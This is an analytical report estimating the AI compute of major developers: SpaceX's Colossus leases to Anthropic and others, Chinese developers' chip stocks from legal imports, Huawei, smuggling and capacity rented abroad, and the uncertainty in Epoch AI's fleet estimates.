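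Epoch expects Colossus 2 to reach 1.82 million H100e in early 2027, when a third building should open. That is equivalent to about 720,000 Blackwells, or 950,000 GPUs with Colossus 1 included. Musk wants more than 1 million GPUs online by the end of 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). His target is nearly achievable if it covers both sites, but looks very ambitious if it means Colossus 2 alone.

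### Renting chips to competitors

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June, and either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice.

SpaceX had reportedly struggled to use Colossus 1 together with its other data centres. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report of communication delays between the sites and mismatched chips. Those problems matter less to a customer that doesn't need to link Colossus 1 to other sites. Meanwhile, SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2.

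The two companies have since extended the deal. In September, 凤凰网 reported a maximum value of $84.5 billion, and Forlini gives $120.5 billion for all the agreements through October. Anthropic expects to have the full capacity in December 2026 and to pay about $3.1 billion a month from then on, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026).

Google began renting 110,000 GPUs in October for $920 million a month. Epoch presumes that they are Blackwells, which makes them worth about 278,000 H100e. An average month has 730 hours, so the price is:

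$920 million ÷ (278,000 × 730 hours) ≈ $4.53 per H100e-hour

That is $11.46 per GPU-hour, about 3.5 times the $3.30 that SemiAnalysis found for three-year GB200 rentals in August 2025. The 30% rise in rental prices that Epoch reported in May explains only a small part of the difference. Google was probably also paying for quick access, since SpaceX had many chips running or nearly ready when AI companies were short of them.

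The smallest known customer is the start-up Reflection AI, which pays $150 million a month through 2029, or $6.3 billion in total, according to *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026). That total covers 42 months, so the payments probably started in July 2026.

Only the Google lease has a public chip count. The last column below shows what each fee would rent at Google's price.

| Customer | Monthly fee | H100e at $4.53 an hour |
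|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, original terms | $1.25 billion | 378,000 |
| Anthropic, from December 2026 | About $3.1 billion | 937,000 |
| Google | $920 million | 278,000 |
| Reflection AI | $150 million | 45,000 |

The first row is plausible because it equals all of Colossus 1 plus about 100,000 H100e at Colossus 2. Anthropic might have paid more per chip than Google, but it must have paid less than $6.20 per H100e-hour. That would have been the price if its $1.25 billion had rented only Colossus 1, and the contract also covered part of Colossus 2. At $6.20, the $3.1 billion would rent about 685,000 H100e.

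SpaceX's revenue suggests that the expansion began before October. Its AI business took in $7.56 billion in the third quarter (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*), compared with $818 million in the first quarter, before the leases. Anthropic's original fee and Reflection's payments account for about $4.2 billion of the increase. Some of the remaining $2.5 billion came from Cursor, a coding software company that SpaceX bought in 2026, but much of it probably came from higher payments by Anthropic.

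Musk said in November that Anthropic wanted another 10 gigawatts from SpaceX, according to Seyfferth (2026), in *Musk*. That would be almost eight times the IT power of both Colossus sites in June, but his statement doesn't show that the companies have signed a contract for it.

### A growing fleet with less for Grok

Epoch subtracts leased chips from SpaceXAI's available fleet, as it does for DeepMind's. That fleet therefore shrinks whenever SpaceX leases out more chips than it adds. The table subtracts leased chips from Epoch's counts for Colossus, using Google's price to estimate how many chips Anthropic and Reflection rent. It leaves out chips that SpaceXAI rents elsewhere.

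| Date | Colossus total | Leased out | Left for SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 0.55 million H100e | 0 | 0.55 million |
| April 2026 | 0.83 million | 0 | 0.83 million |
| July 2026 | 1.39 million | 0.42 million | 0.97 million |
| Early 2027 (forecast) | 2.10 million | 1.26 million | 0.84 million |

Between July and early 2027, the total would grow by about half, while SpaceXAI's part would shrink by 13%. Epoch's own figure for mid-2026 is somewhat higher, at 1.1 million, because it subtracts only Colossus 1. SpaceXAI shares the remaining chips with Cursor's staff, who develop models jointly with it.

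SpaceXAI's shortage of chips could be much worse for a few weeks around the new year. Anthropic's full capacity is due in December, but Epoch doesn't expect the third building at Colossus 2 until late February. If SpaceX had added nothing since June, its leases would leave only about 130,000 H100e for SpaceXAI, fewer than it had at the end of 2024. Even if Anthropic were paying $6.20 an hour, about 380,000 would remain.

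SpaceX has probably added chips since June, given its $19.6 billion of capital spending in the third quarter. In the first quarter, 76% of its capital spending went to AI. If that share held and each gigawatt of IT power cost $38 billion, as Epoch estimates, the third quarter's spending would pay for about 400 megawatts, or 460,000 H100e. If all those chips were running by January, SpaceXAI would have around 590,000 H100e, roughly what it had a year earlier. But companies often pay for equipment well before they can use it, so some of those chips may not start running until the third building opens.

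SpaceX can eventually take the leased chips back. In May, Musk described the original Anthropic deal as a 180-day lease and wrote that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's." The later agreements are longer. Cape Fear Advisors calculate in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026) that either side can first give notice in January 2027 under one agreement and in March under the other. April 2027 is therefore the earliest that SpaceX could recover any of Anthropic's chips by giving notice.

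## Chinese developers: export controls, Huawei chips and capacity rented abroad

Outsiders have much less evidence about Chinese developers than about American ones. OpenAI has published its capacity in gigawatts and SpaceX lists GPUs in its securities filings, but estimators have no comparable figures for ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek or Moonshot. Nvidia's accounts show roughly how much it sells to China but not which companies bought the chips. Outsiders also have to estimate the sales of Huawei, the largest Chinese chip designer. Smugglers hide their shipments, and chips that a Chinese company rents abroad count as the cloud provider's. For ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the analyst Aqib Zakaria asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves Chinese companies, but none would tell him.

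Epoch AI therefore puts all Chinese companies into a single category. The Federal Reserve (2026) uses Epoch's data to compare countries' AI clusters. It treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

### Five percent or ten

Epoch estimated in April 2026 that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or a little over 1 million H100e. Its AI Chip Imports explorer, introduced in late October 2026, gives a figure twice as high. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 10% of global compute since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States.

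The first figure counts chips by owner. It covers official sales by Nvidia and AMD to Chinese companies, plus Huawei's Ascend chips, but leaves out smuggled chips and chips from smaller Chinese designers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* explains that the explorer counts chips by the country they ended up in, using customs records and data on domestic production. The explorer probably includes many smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that selling export-controlled chips is legal within China, so importers have little reason to hide them from Chinese customs.

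Adding the missing chips to the ownership count brings the two figures closer together. The table combines Epoch's and ChinaTalk's estimates and shows them as shares of the world total of 20 million H100e.

| Chips in China, end of 2025 | H100e | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD, official sales | 420,000 | 2.1% |
| Huawei | 700,000 | 3.5% |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 660,000 | 3.3% |
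| Other Chinese designers | 204,000 | 1.0% |
| Total | 1.98 million | 9.9% |

The match is this close partly by luck, since the smuggling estimate alone could be off by several hundred thousand H100e, and the explorer may cover some of 2026 and include some foreign-owned chips in China. But the 5% and 10% figures are compatible, and 10% is the better figure for chips physically in China.

Neither figure includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk adds them and gets 2.8 million H100e.

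| Source | ChinaTalk's median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 H100e | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 H100e | 194,000 to 1.35 million |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 H100e | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1.03 million H100e | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million H100e | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The range for the total adds up the four low ends and the four high ends, so a true 90% interval would probably be narrower. A colleague of Zakaria's separately estimated how much computing power China would need to train and serve its models, and also arrived at roughly 2.8 million. This is only mild support, because ChinaTalk says it is confident only that the number is right within an order of magnitude.

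A reader's comment under the article cites an official Chinese figure of 1,590,000 petaflops (quadrillion operations per second) at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100e if it refers to 16-bit arithmetic, not far below the 1.98 million above, or half as much if it refers to 8-bit arithmetic.

### Nvidia chips bought under changing rules

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic about as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower links between chips. A year later the US government restricted those too, and Nvidia designed the much slower H20. The table gives ChinaTalk's figures for legal purchases, most of which come from Epoch's data.

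| Chip | Sold to China until | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI308X | April 2025 | 32,500 | 22,000 |

The A100 count is the least certain, because Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide. Epoch AI assumes that Chinese customers bought 10% to 20% of all A100s before the controls. The later chips are easier to count because Nvidia made them for China.

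H100-equivalents understate what the H20s can do. Chinese buyers paid almost $18 billion for them, or about $80,000 per H100e, more than five times the price per H100e of a GB200. They were paying largely for the H20's memory, which is very fast. ChinaTalk considers the chip arguably better than an H100 for inference.

The US government required a licence for the H20 from April 2025 and relaxed the rule in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip. The US later approved exports of the H200, which counts as one H100e. Nvidia had shipped none under these licences by the end of January 2026, and none of the totals above includes them. Large H200 sales would quickly make those totals out of date. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* considers a case in which China receives 3 million H200s in 2026, which would provide more computing power than ChinaTalk estimated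 China had in total. There is no reliable public count of how many have arrived.

### Converting a Huawei chip

Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of new computing power, based on chips' rated speed and official sales. Nvidia's total in China at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, was still larger, at about 1.06 million H100e compared with Huawei's 700,000.

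Huawei's main product in 2025 was the Ascend 910C. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* gives the speed of a system with 384 of these chips as 300 quadrillion dense 16-bit operations per second. A chip that handles 8-bit numbers typically does so twice as fast, so:

300 quadrillion ÷ 384 ≈ 781 trillion 16-bit operations per second

781 trillion × 2 ÷ 1,979 trillion ≈ 0.79 H100e

Epoch counts Huawei's 910C as 0.76 to 0.77 H100-equivalents (H100e). The older 910B counts as about 0.34. The new 950DT is rated lower than the 910C, at about 0.49 H100e on the figures Epoch uses for a planned data centre. But according to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026), it needs only about a third as much energy per token as the 910C.

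The 910C's rating depends on its integer arithmetic, because the chip lacks the 8-bit floating-point format that DeepSeek uses for training. DeepSeek has run its models on the 910C by converting them to integers. This rating is also less reliable for training than for inference. A GB300 has 3.3 times the rated speed of a 910C, but Cunningham estimates that it delivers three to five times as much inference as an Ascend chip and eight to ten times as much training. Counting Huawei's chips by rated speed therefore overstates their training capacity by a factor of two to three, if the Nvidia chips reach their usual share of peak speed.

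### How many chips Huawei makes

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 ranged from 200,000 to 805,000 Ascends, as described earlier. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites a reported target of 400,000 Ascend 910s for that year. The target covers both versions of the chip, so it could mean from 134,000 H100e, if all were 910Bs, to about 308,000, if all were 910Cs. It is also unclear how many chips fail. Epoch notes that Huawei's chips tend to have many defects, so estimates of chips produced will be higher than estimates of working chips.

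Epoch's current count is near the top of the range. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts cumulative sales at 907,000 Ascend 910Cs and 600,000 Ascend 910Bs by the end of March 2026. Together, these chips equal about 0.9 million H100e.

Forecasts differ even more, mainly because China has only begun to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and gets almost three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these differences would limit Huawei's output of computing power to about 0.5% of Nvidia's. Yet Epoch's sales data put Huawei at 4.5% of Nvidia's in the last quarter of 2025. The gap may exist because Huawei made its earlier chips with stockpiled foreign memory, in which case its past sales are a poor guide to what it can make next.

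The Council on Foreign Relations takes the pessimistic view, arguing that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. That is consistent with the memory forecast but not with the sales count, which puts Huawei at 132,000 H100e a quarter in late 2025. A hundred times that would be 13.2 million a quarter, more than four times Nvidia's shipments at the time.

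Nine smaller Chinese designers have sold about 1.2 million chips in total, which ChinaTalk rates at only 204,000 H100e. Alibaba's T-Head is the largest, with an estimated 470,000 chips, or 70,500 H100e. Cambricon, Hygon and Baidu's Kunlunxin each sold between 160,000 and 200,000 chips. Developers can use the different designers' chips for separate jobs, but the chips' software and networking differ too much to combine them easily in one large training run.

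### Smuggled chips

Epoch's median estimate for smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. About 159,000 arrived in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025, when smugglers could get Blackwells. (The yearly medians don't add up exactly to the median total.)

Epoch gets the figure by blending two estimates. One starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say smugglers diverted, which total 282,000 H100e. Two unsettled cases make up about 90% of that. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, or roughly 141,000 H100e. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported about 50,000 more GPUs than Nvidia found in its data centres, which Epoch converts to 111,000 H100e. In the Supermicro indictment, prosecutors state explicitly only that $510 million of servers reached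 China, and Epoch allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips did.

Epoch then divides by the share of smuggled chips that investigators find, which it estimates at 10% to 80%, with a median of about 25%. If investigators had found 200,000 H100e that actually reached China, the total would be 2 million at a 10% share, 800,000 at 25%, and 250,000 at 80%. After Epoch adjusts for false or overstated accusations, this method gives a median of about 530,000 H100e.

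The other estimate multiplies the number of dealers selling smuggled chips in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. It adds chips that buyers bring in without a dealer. The median is about 700,000, but the interval reaches 2.3 million.

The two results support each other less than they appear to, because both rely on some of the same press reports. ChinaTalk's lower figure of 452,000 also rose a great deal when the Supermicro case became public, with its estimate for 2025 going from 240,000 H100e to 312,000.

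Trade records provide newer evidence. In the 15 months to June 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia. They cost $80,000 to $150,000 each, within the price range of AI servers. Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips but doesn't prove smuggling. Countries sometimes record the same trade differently, for instance when goods pass through a third country.

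The $3.2 billion gap would amount to about 128,000 H100e at $25,000 per H100, the price in one of Epoch's cases, or about 180,000 with the mix of chips in the Supermicro case. Epoch's 660,000 already allows for undetected smuggling, so neither number should be added to it. Some of the servers may also belong to cases on Epoch's list, since Megaspeed's data centres are in Malaysia.

### Capacity rented abroad

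Chinese companies can use the latest Nvidia chips without smuggling them, because US rules generally allow them to rent chips in other countries, subject to checks on the customer and the use. Epoch AI's ownership count assigns these chips to the cloud company, while the imports explorer counts them in the country where they are installed.

ChinaTalk's median estimate of 1.03 million H100e would make rented capacity the largest source of computing power for Chinese companies. The biggest item is a cluster that Oracle provides to ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. The estimate also covers Tencent and Alibaba projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and smaller amounts in American, European and other Asian data centres. Only a few sites have a confirmed GPU count. ChinaTalk also multiplies the total to allow for undiscovered contracts, but there is hardly any evidence for the size of that multiplier.

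ChinaTalk doubts that this capacity is much use for large training runs because of the delay in sending data between China and the sites. That objection looks weak, because chips exchange data during training mainly with others at the same site, and engineers in China can manage the job remotely. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle, as a reader pointed out.

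Counting rented chips therefore makes a large difference when comparing developers. If ChinaTalk is right, chips rented abroad add about 50% to the computing power inside China, and ByteDance probably has the largest share of them.

### DeepSeek: 2,048 GPUs or 50,000

DeepSeek is the only one of the five developers with a usable estimate of its whole fleet, and people have argued about the fleet's size since the company became famous. In December 2024 DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s for about 2.8 million GPU-hours, which is just under two months with all the chips running. In January 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had access to about 50,000 Hopper GPUs.

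These numbers are compatible, because the first covers one training run and the second covers everything DeepSeek could use. The second is also smaller than it sounds. SemiAnalysis thought that about 10,000 of the GPUs were H800s and 10,000 were H100s. If the other 30,000 were H20s, the total was:

20,000 × 1 + 30,000 × 0.15 = 24,500 H100e

A newer figure comes from a transcript of a private investor meeting, dated 20 May 2026, in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put the company's computing power at about 20,000 "H-equivalents", presumably H100s or H800s. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网, which published the transcript in *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), warned that speech-recognition software had produced the text, that numbers might be wrong and that DeepSeek had not confirmed it. But *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that institutional investors in DeepSeek confirmed that the content was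 genuine.

Liang also said that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek about 16,000 Ascend 950s, which he considered equal to 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwells. That would be about 10,000 H100e, or 8,000 at the rating Epoch uses for the 950DT. It isn't clear whether the 20,000 already includes them, so a reasonable estimate for May 2026 is 20,000 to 30,000 H100e. OpenAI had about 1.74 million five months earlier, roughly 60 to 90 times as many.

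Whether such a small fleet could support DeepSeek's business depends partly on which model handles the work. Cunningham estimates that the company's paying customers use 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. The 16,000 Ascends alone could process 11 to 17 trillion a day if most of the work went to the smaller of DeepSeek's two current models, or 3 to 5 trillion if all of it went to the larger one.

An estimate based on revenue is similar. Liang said that DeepSeek sets its prices to recover the cost of its hardware in ten months. Stewart puts its revenue in autumn 2026 at about $1 billion a year, so ten months of revenue would pay for about $830 million of hardware. At $25,000 per H100e, that would be 33,000 H100e for serving customers. The true number would be lower if the $830 million also covers networks and other equipment.

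The leaked figure may still be too low. Liang was describing a chip shortage to people he wanted money from, and he had good reason not to mention any chips that had reached China illegally. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, Will DePue examined the published weights of models by DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies. The weights contained traces of their random starting values, and the patterns in six models released since April 2026 matched those that Blackwell GPUs produce. This is strong evidence that the companies had access to Blackwells, but it can't show how many they used or whether the chips were smuggled or rented abroad.

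DeepSeek's fleet could soon be several times larger. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the company plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre it is building. That would add roughly 80,000 H100e, for inference only. The schedule depends on how fast Huawei can make the chips. Even then, DeepSeek's whole fleet would have less computing power than the 50,000 GB300s (127,000 H100e) that Liang said it would take just to train a model as large as the world's largest.

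### What exists for the other developers

The best available figures for the remaining companies describe only parts of their fleets.

| Developer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | No sound estimate | No sound estimate; largest known overseas cluster is in Johor (ChinaTalk, early 2026) |
| Alibaba | No sound estimate | 70,500 H100e of T-Head chips sold to all customers (ChinaTalk, early 2026) |
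| Tencent | No sound estimate | No sound estimate; some capacity in Southeast Asia (ChinaTalk, early 2026) |
| DeepSeek | About 25,000 H100e (SemiAnalysis, January) | 20,000 to 30,000 H100e (leaked transcript, May) |
| Moonshot | No sound estimate | No sound estimate; evidence of Blackwell use (Unemployment Labs, November) |

Alibaba's figure may include many T-Head chips that other companies use, so it is not a minimum for Alibaba's fleet. It also excludes all the chips Alibaba bought from Nvidia or rents abroad.

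Revenue can't supply the missing fleet estimates for the larger companies. ByteDance's AI revenue is about four times DeepSeek's, but ByteDance also needs accelerators to run free chatbots and recommend videos, so its fleet could be far more than four times as large as DeepSeek's.

The size of Moonshot's models gives a rough minimum for its chip fleet. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 GB300s could have done the main training run for Kimi K3 in about five days. That is 250,000 GPU-days, which 2,800 GB300s could complete in about 90 days. The final run may be a fifth or less of the computing needed to develop a model. If so, the whole project would have needed at least 3,400 GB300s, or about 9,000 H100e, running for a year. This estimate depends on a guess about how much text Moonshot used, and it excludes the chips that serve Kimi's users.

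The food delivery company Meituan has disclosed more than any of the five. It trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Meituan didn't name the chip but said it had less memory than an H800, which rules out the 910C and suggests the 910B or something similar. If the chips were 910Bs, the cluster had about 17,000 H100e, or 6% of the first cluster at Colossus 2.

### Horinger and the gap to US sites

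Huawei's data centre campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI sites in China. Cottier and Bye estimated its size from satellite images, using the kind of cooling model Epoch applied to Colossus 2. They excluded one of the campus's three zones because its buildings had too few cooling towers for AI servers. That left four completed buildings, with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power.

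Three of them showed signs of operating by August 2026. In some satellite images, the cooling fans had coloured ghosts around them, which appear when the object photographed is moving. Epoch AI assumes that about 76% of the rack space is in use, the reported rate for the surrounding district, and that it holds the chips Huawei was selling four months earlier. On those assumptions, Epoch estimates about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The dates below come from Epoch's *Huawei Horinger*.

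| Date | Buildings running | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | 2 | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | 3 | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (forecast) | 4 | 216 MW | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (forecast) | 5 | 351 MW | 141,000 |

Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger, because it has 5.6 times the IT power and its chips provide about 1,175 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 476 at Horinger. China can build larger sites and supply them with electricity, but matching Colossus 2 at Horinger's efficiency would take almost 2.5 gigawatts and about 1.5 million 910Cs, far more than Huawei had sold by March.

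Epoch searched broadly, though it may have missed some sites, and found only two others in China likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The gap between the countries' largest sites is wider than the gap between their totals. Colossus 2 has 14 times the computing power of Horinger, while the United States has about seven times as much as China in total, based on the imports explorer's figures. China's chips seem to be spread across more, smaller sites, which matters more for training a very large model than for serving users.

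The chips at Horinger also don't show how much computing capacity any one developer has. Huawei owns them, probably serves many customers there, and hasn't named those customers.

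## How uncertain the counts are, and why

There is too little evidence to give any Chinese developer's fleet a sound 90% interval, so uncertainty can be compared only among the five large US developers. Epoch AI's intervals for the end of 2025 differ a lot in width. They can be compared simply by dividing each interval's upper end by its lower end.

The last column of the table estimates what the ratio would be if outsiders knew the most important input exactly. This estimate is not Epoch's, but it combines Epoch's ranges for the other inputs.

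| Developer | Median | 90% interval | Upper ÷ lower | Most important input | Ratio if that input were certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | 635,000 H100e | 587,000 to 787,000 | 1.3 | Whether the second cluster at Colossus 2 was running | 1.2 |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 1.7 | IT power behind the "1.9 gigawatts" | 1.4 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 842,000 to 1.72 million | 2.0 | IT power | 1.4 |
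| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 2.5 | DeepMind's share of Google's running chips | 1.7 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1.64 million | 2.7 | The lab's share of Meta's running chips | 1.8 |

The estimates for the labs inside Google and Meta are the least certain because Epoch has to multiply each company's total by its lab's share, which neither company publishes. Epoch's ranges for all the chips Google and Meta were running are about as narrow, in relative terms, as its range for OpenAI. When OpenAI rents more chips, the deal produces a bill, a contract and revenue in a supplier's accounts, but outsiders have no such records when Google moves chips from YouTube to DeepMind.

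Better data on Google's purchases would therefore reduce the uncertainty only slightly. If Google published exactly how many chips it owned, DeepMind's ratio would fall only from 2.5 to about 2.4. SpaceXAI also has a parent company, but it was the only user of the Colossus sites until May 2026, so Epoch didn't have to estimate its share.

### Who had the most chips

Epoch AI writes that OpenAI "may have had a narrow lead" over DeepMind, without giving a probability. The published medians and intervals are enough for a rough one, if we treat the two estimates as independent lognormal distributions. For a lognormal distribution, the 90% interval determines the standard deviation on a logarithmic scale:

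standard deviation = ln(upper end ÷ lower end) ÷ 3.29

This gives standard deviations of 0.17 for OpenAI and 0.28 for DeepMind. The standard deviation of the difference is √(0.17² + 0.28²), or about 0.33. OpenAI's median is 10% higher than DeepMind's, a gap of 0.096 on the same scale, or 0.29 standard deviations. The probability that OpenAI had the larger fleet is therefore about 61%.

The same calculation for other pairs gives the following. None of these probabilities comes from Epoch.

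| Pair | Probability that the first had more |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 61% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 92% |
| Google DeepMind and Anthropic | 79% |
| Anthropic and Meta Superintelligence Labs | 68% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI | 92% |

Neither assumption is quite right. OpenAI's distribution has a long lower tail, because Epoch allows a 10% chance that the 1.9 gigawatts was facility power. Treating that case separately still gives a probability of about 61%. The estimates also share some inputs, including the deployment lag. If the lag were identical for both companies, it would raise the probability only to about 63%.

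Shared inputs matter more for OpenAI and Anthropic. The power figures for both companies come from OpenAI, so if it was quoting facility power, both fleets are probably smaller than Epoch AI estimates, but OpenAI's is still larger. OpenAI also raised about 50% more money than Anthropic in 2025. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that OpenAI had significantly more computing power, and a probability of 92% looks too low.

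### Errors that would move several estimates at once

Each interval covers one developer, so the intervals don't show how a single mistake could affect several developers' counts at once. The clearest example is the deployment lag, for which Epoch AI uses the same range, half a quarter to two quarters, to estimate how many of Google's and Meta's chips were running and how many of OpenAI's were Blackwells.

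If the true lag were two quarters everywhere, the estimates would fall to about 1.26 million H100e for DeepMind, 850,000 for Meta's lab and 1.45 million for OpenAI. The combined drop would be around 760,000 H100e, more than SpaceXAI's fleet, but the order of the three would stay the same.

The counts for Google and Meta also both depend on the prices Epoch assumes for Nvidia's chips. If the chips cost 10% more than Epoch assumes, Nvidia sold about 9% fewer of them, and both counts are too high. SpaceXAI's count would hardly change in either case, because it is based on the company's own statements about how many chips it has.

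Shared errors matter most for totals. The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel out, and a 90% interval for the total would run from about 5.2 to 7.5 million. If every estimate were wrong in the same direction, the interval would run from 4.3 to 8.9 million. The correct interval is somewhere in between, probably closer to the narrower one, because the most uncertain inputs (the shares at Google and Meta) rest on different evidence.

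### Judgement in the form of a distribution

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) acknowledges that the input ranges involve some guesswork. In the details, Epoch calls its range for Meta's split "pretty rough and 'vibe-sy'". Epoch chose 33% and 80% as plausible limits for the lab's share by informed judgment rather than measurement, and a simulation converted those limits into a range of 606,000 to 1.64 million chips.

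One such choice, the 10% chance assigned to facility power, mostly determines the lower end of OpenAI's interval. In a rough reconstruction of the model from its published inputs, the lower end is about 1.4 million H100e if that chance is zero and about 1.1 million if it is 25%. The median only falls from about 1.8 to 1.7 million. Nobody outside OpenAI can show that 10% is a better estimate than 5% or 25%, so the median deserves more trust than the lower end.

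The published figures also have more digits than the models' precision justifies. Epoch gives OpenAI's interval as 1.25 to 2.19 million in one part of its documentation and 1.24 to 2.17 million in another.

Even if Epoch has judged every range perfectly, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five independent 90% intervals does not contain the true value.

### Where a fleet ends

The counts depend on which chips are included, a choice that simulation cannot settle. Epoch AI follows each company's accounting for models that run on partners' clouds, so it includes those chips for Anthropic and tries to exclude them for OpenAI. This makes the two companies' fleets look closer in size than they would under a single rule.

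| Chips on partners' clouds | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI ÷ Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's treatment | 1.74 million H100e | 1.19 million H100e | 1.5 |
| Left out for both | 1.74 million | 1.07 million | 1.6 |
| Included for both (high estimate for OpenAI) | 2.18 million | 1.19 million | 1.8 |

Including Microsoft's chips would move OpenAI's estimate from the middle of its interval to the very top, even with no new evidence about how many chips exist.

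Epoch AI has changed its view of this boundary. In May, it wrote that counting partners' clouds would raise Anthropic's total by roughly 25%. In September, it treated those chips as already part of the total and put them at about 10% of it. The later treatment fits Anthropic's accounts better. The boundary has probably become more important in 2026. Early in the year, OpenAI estimated that applying OpenAI's accounting rules would cut Anthropic's annual revenue rate from $30 billion to $22 billion.

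For Google and Meta, the difficulty is deciding which work counts as the lab's. Epoch has no definition that separates frontier uses from uses such as video generation. It argues that its range for Google is already wide enough to cover this. That is a reasonable shortcut, but it combines uncertainty about how the chips are used with uncertainty about which uses count. Even if Meta published a full breakdown of its chips, people could still disagree about whether a language model that sorts Instagram posts belongs to the lab. Reclassifying a tenth of Meta's running chips would change the lab's total by about 170,000 H100e, or 17%.

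### Counting leased chips twice

Rented chips can pass through more than two companies. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft gets some of its computing power from smaller cloud companies and rents it out again. Microsoft is probably CoreWeave's largest customer. If customers' shares of CoreWeave's chips matched their shares of its 2025 revenue, Microsoft was renting 72% of the chips, or about 560,000 H100e, at the end of that year. Any of these chips that Microsoft rented to OpenAI could appear in all three companies' announcements.

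Epoch avoids this by counting owners and users separately, but its models don't ensure that the users' fleets are consistent with each other. Epoch estimates Anthropic's fleet from electrical power and DeepMind's from shares of Google's chips. If Anthropic rented 200,000 H100e more in TPUs than Epoch estimates, those chips had to come from DeepMind, another Google Cloud customer or some other use at Google. Epoch's model for DeepMind doesn't adjust for this.

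The only confirmed double counting involved Oracle's Nvidia chips. It inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e until Epoch AI corrected it on 15 April 2026, nine days after launching its chip-ownership explorer.

### How much published estimates have changed

Comparing successive estimates of the same quantity tests the uncertainty more directly than the intervals do, because it shows how far off the earlier estimates were. But some changes that look like revisions don't correct an earlier estimate.

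Epoch AI's estimate of the share of the world's AI computing power owned by the large US hyperscalers rose from "about two-thirds" to 71%. *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (Network World, 10 April 2026) cited Epoch for the earlier figure but gave it as more than 60%, which is consistent with two-thirds but makes the increase look much larger than it was.

The Oracle mistake explains nearly all of the rest. The hyperscalers' count stayed at 14 million H100e, which is two-thirds of the original world total of 21 million but 70% of the corrected total of 20 million. Epoch's launch announcement is still dated 6 April but now gives the share as over 70%, so readers won't find the original figure there.

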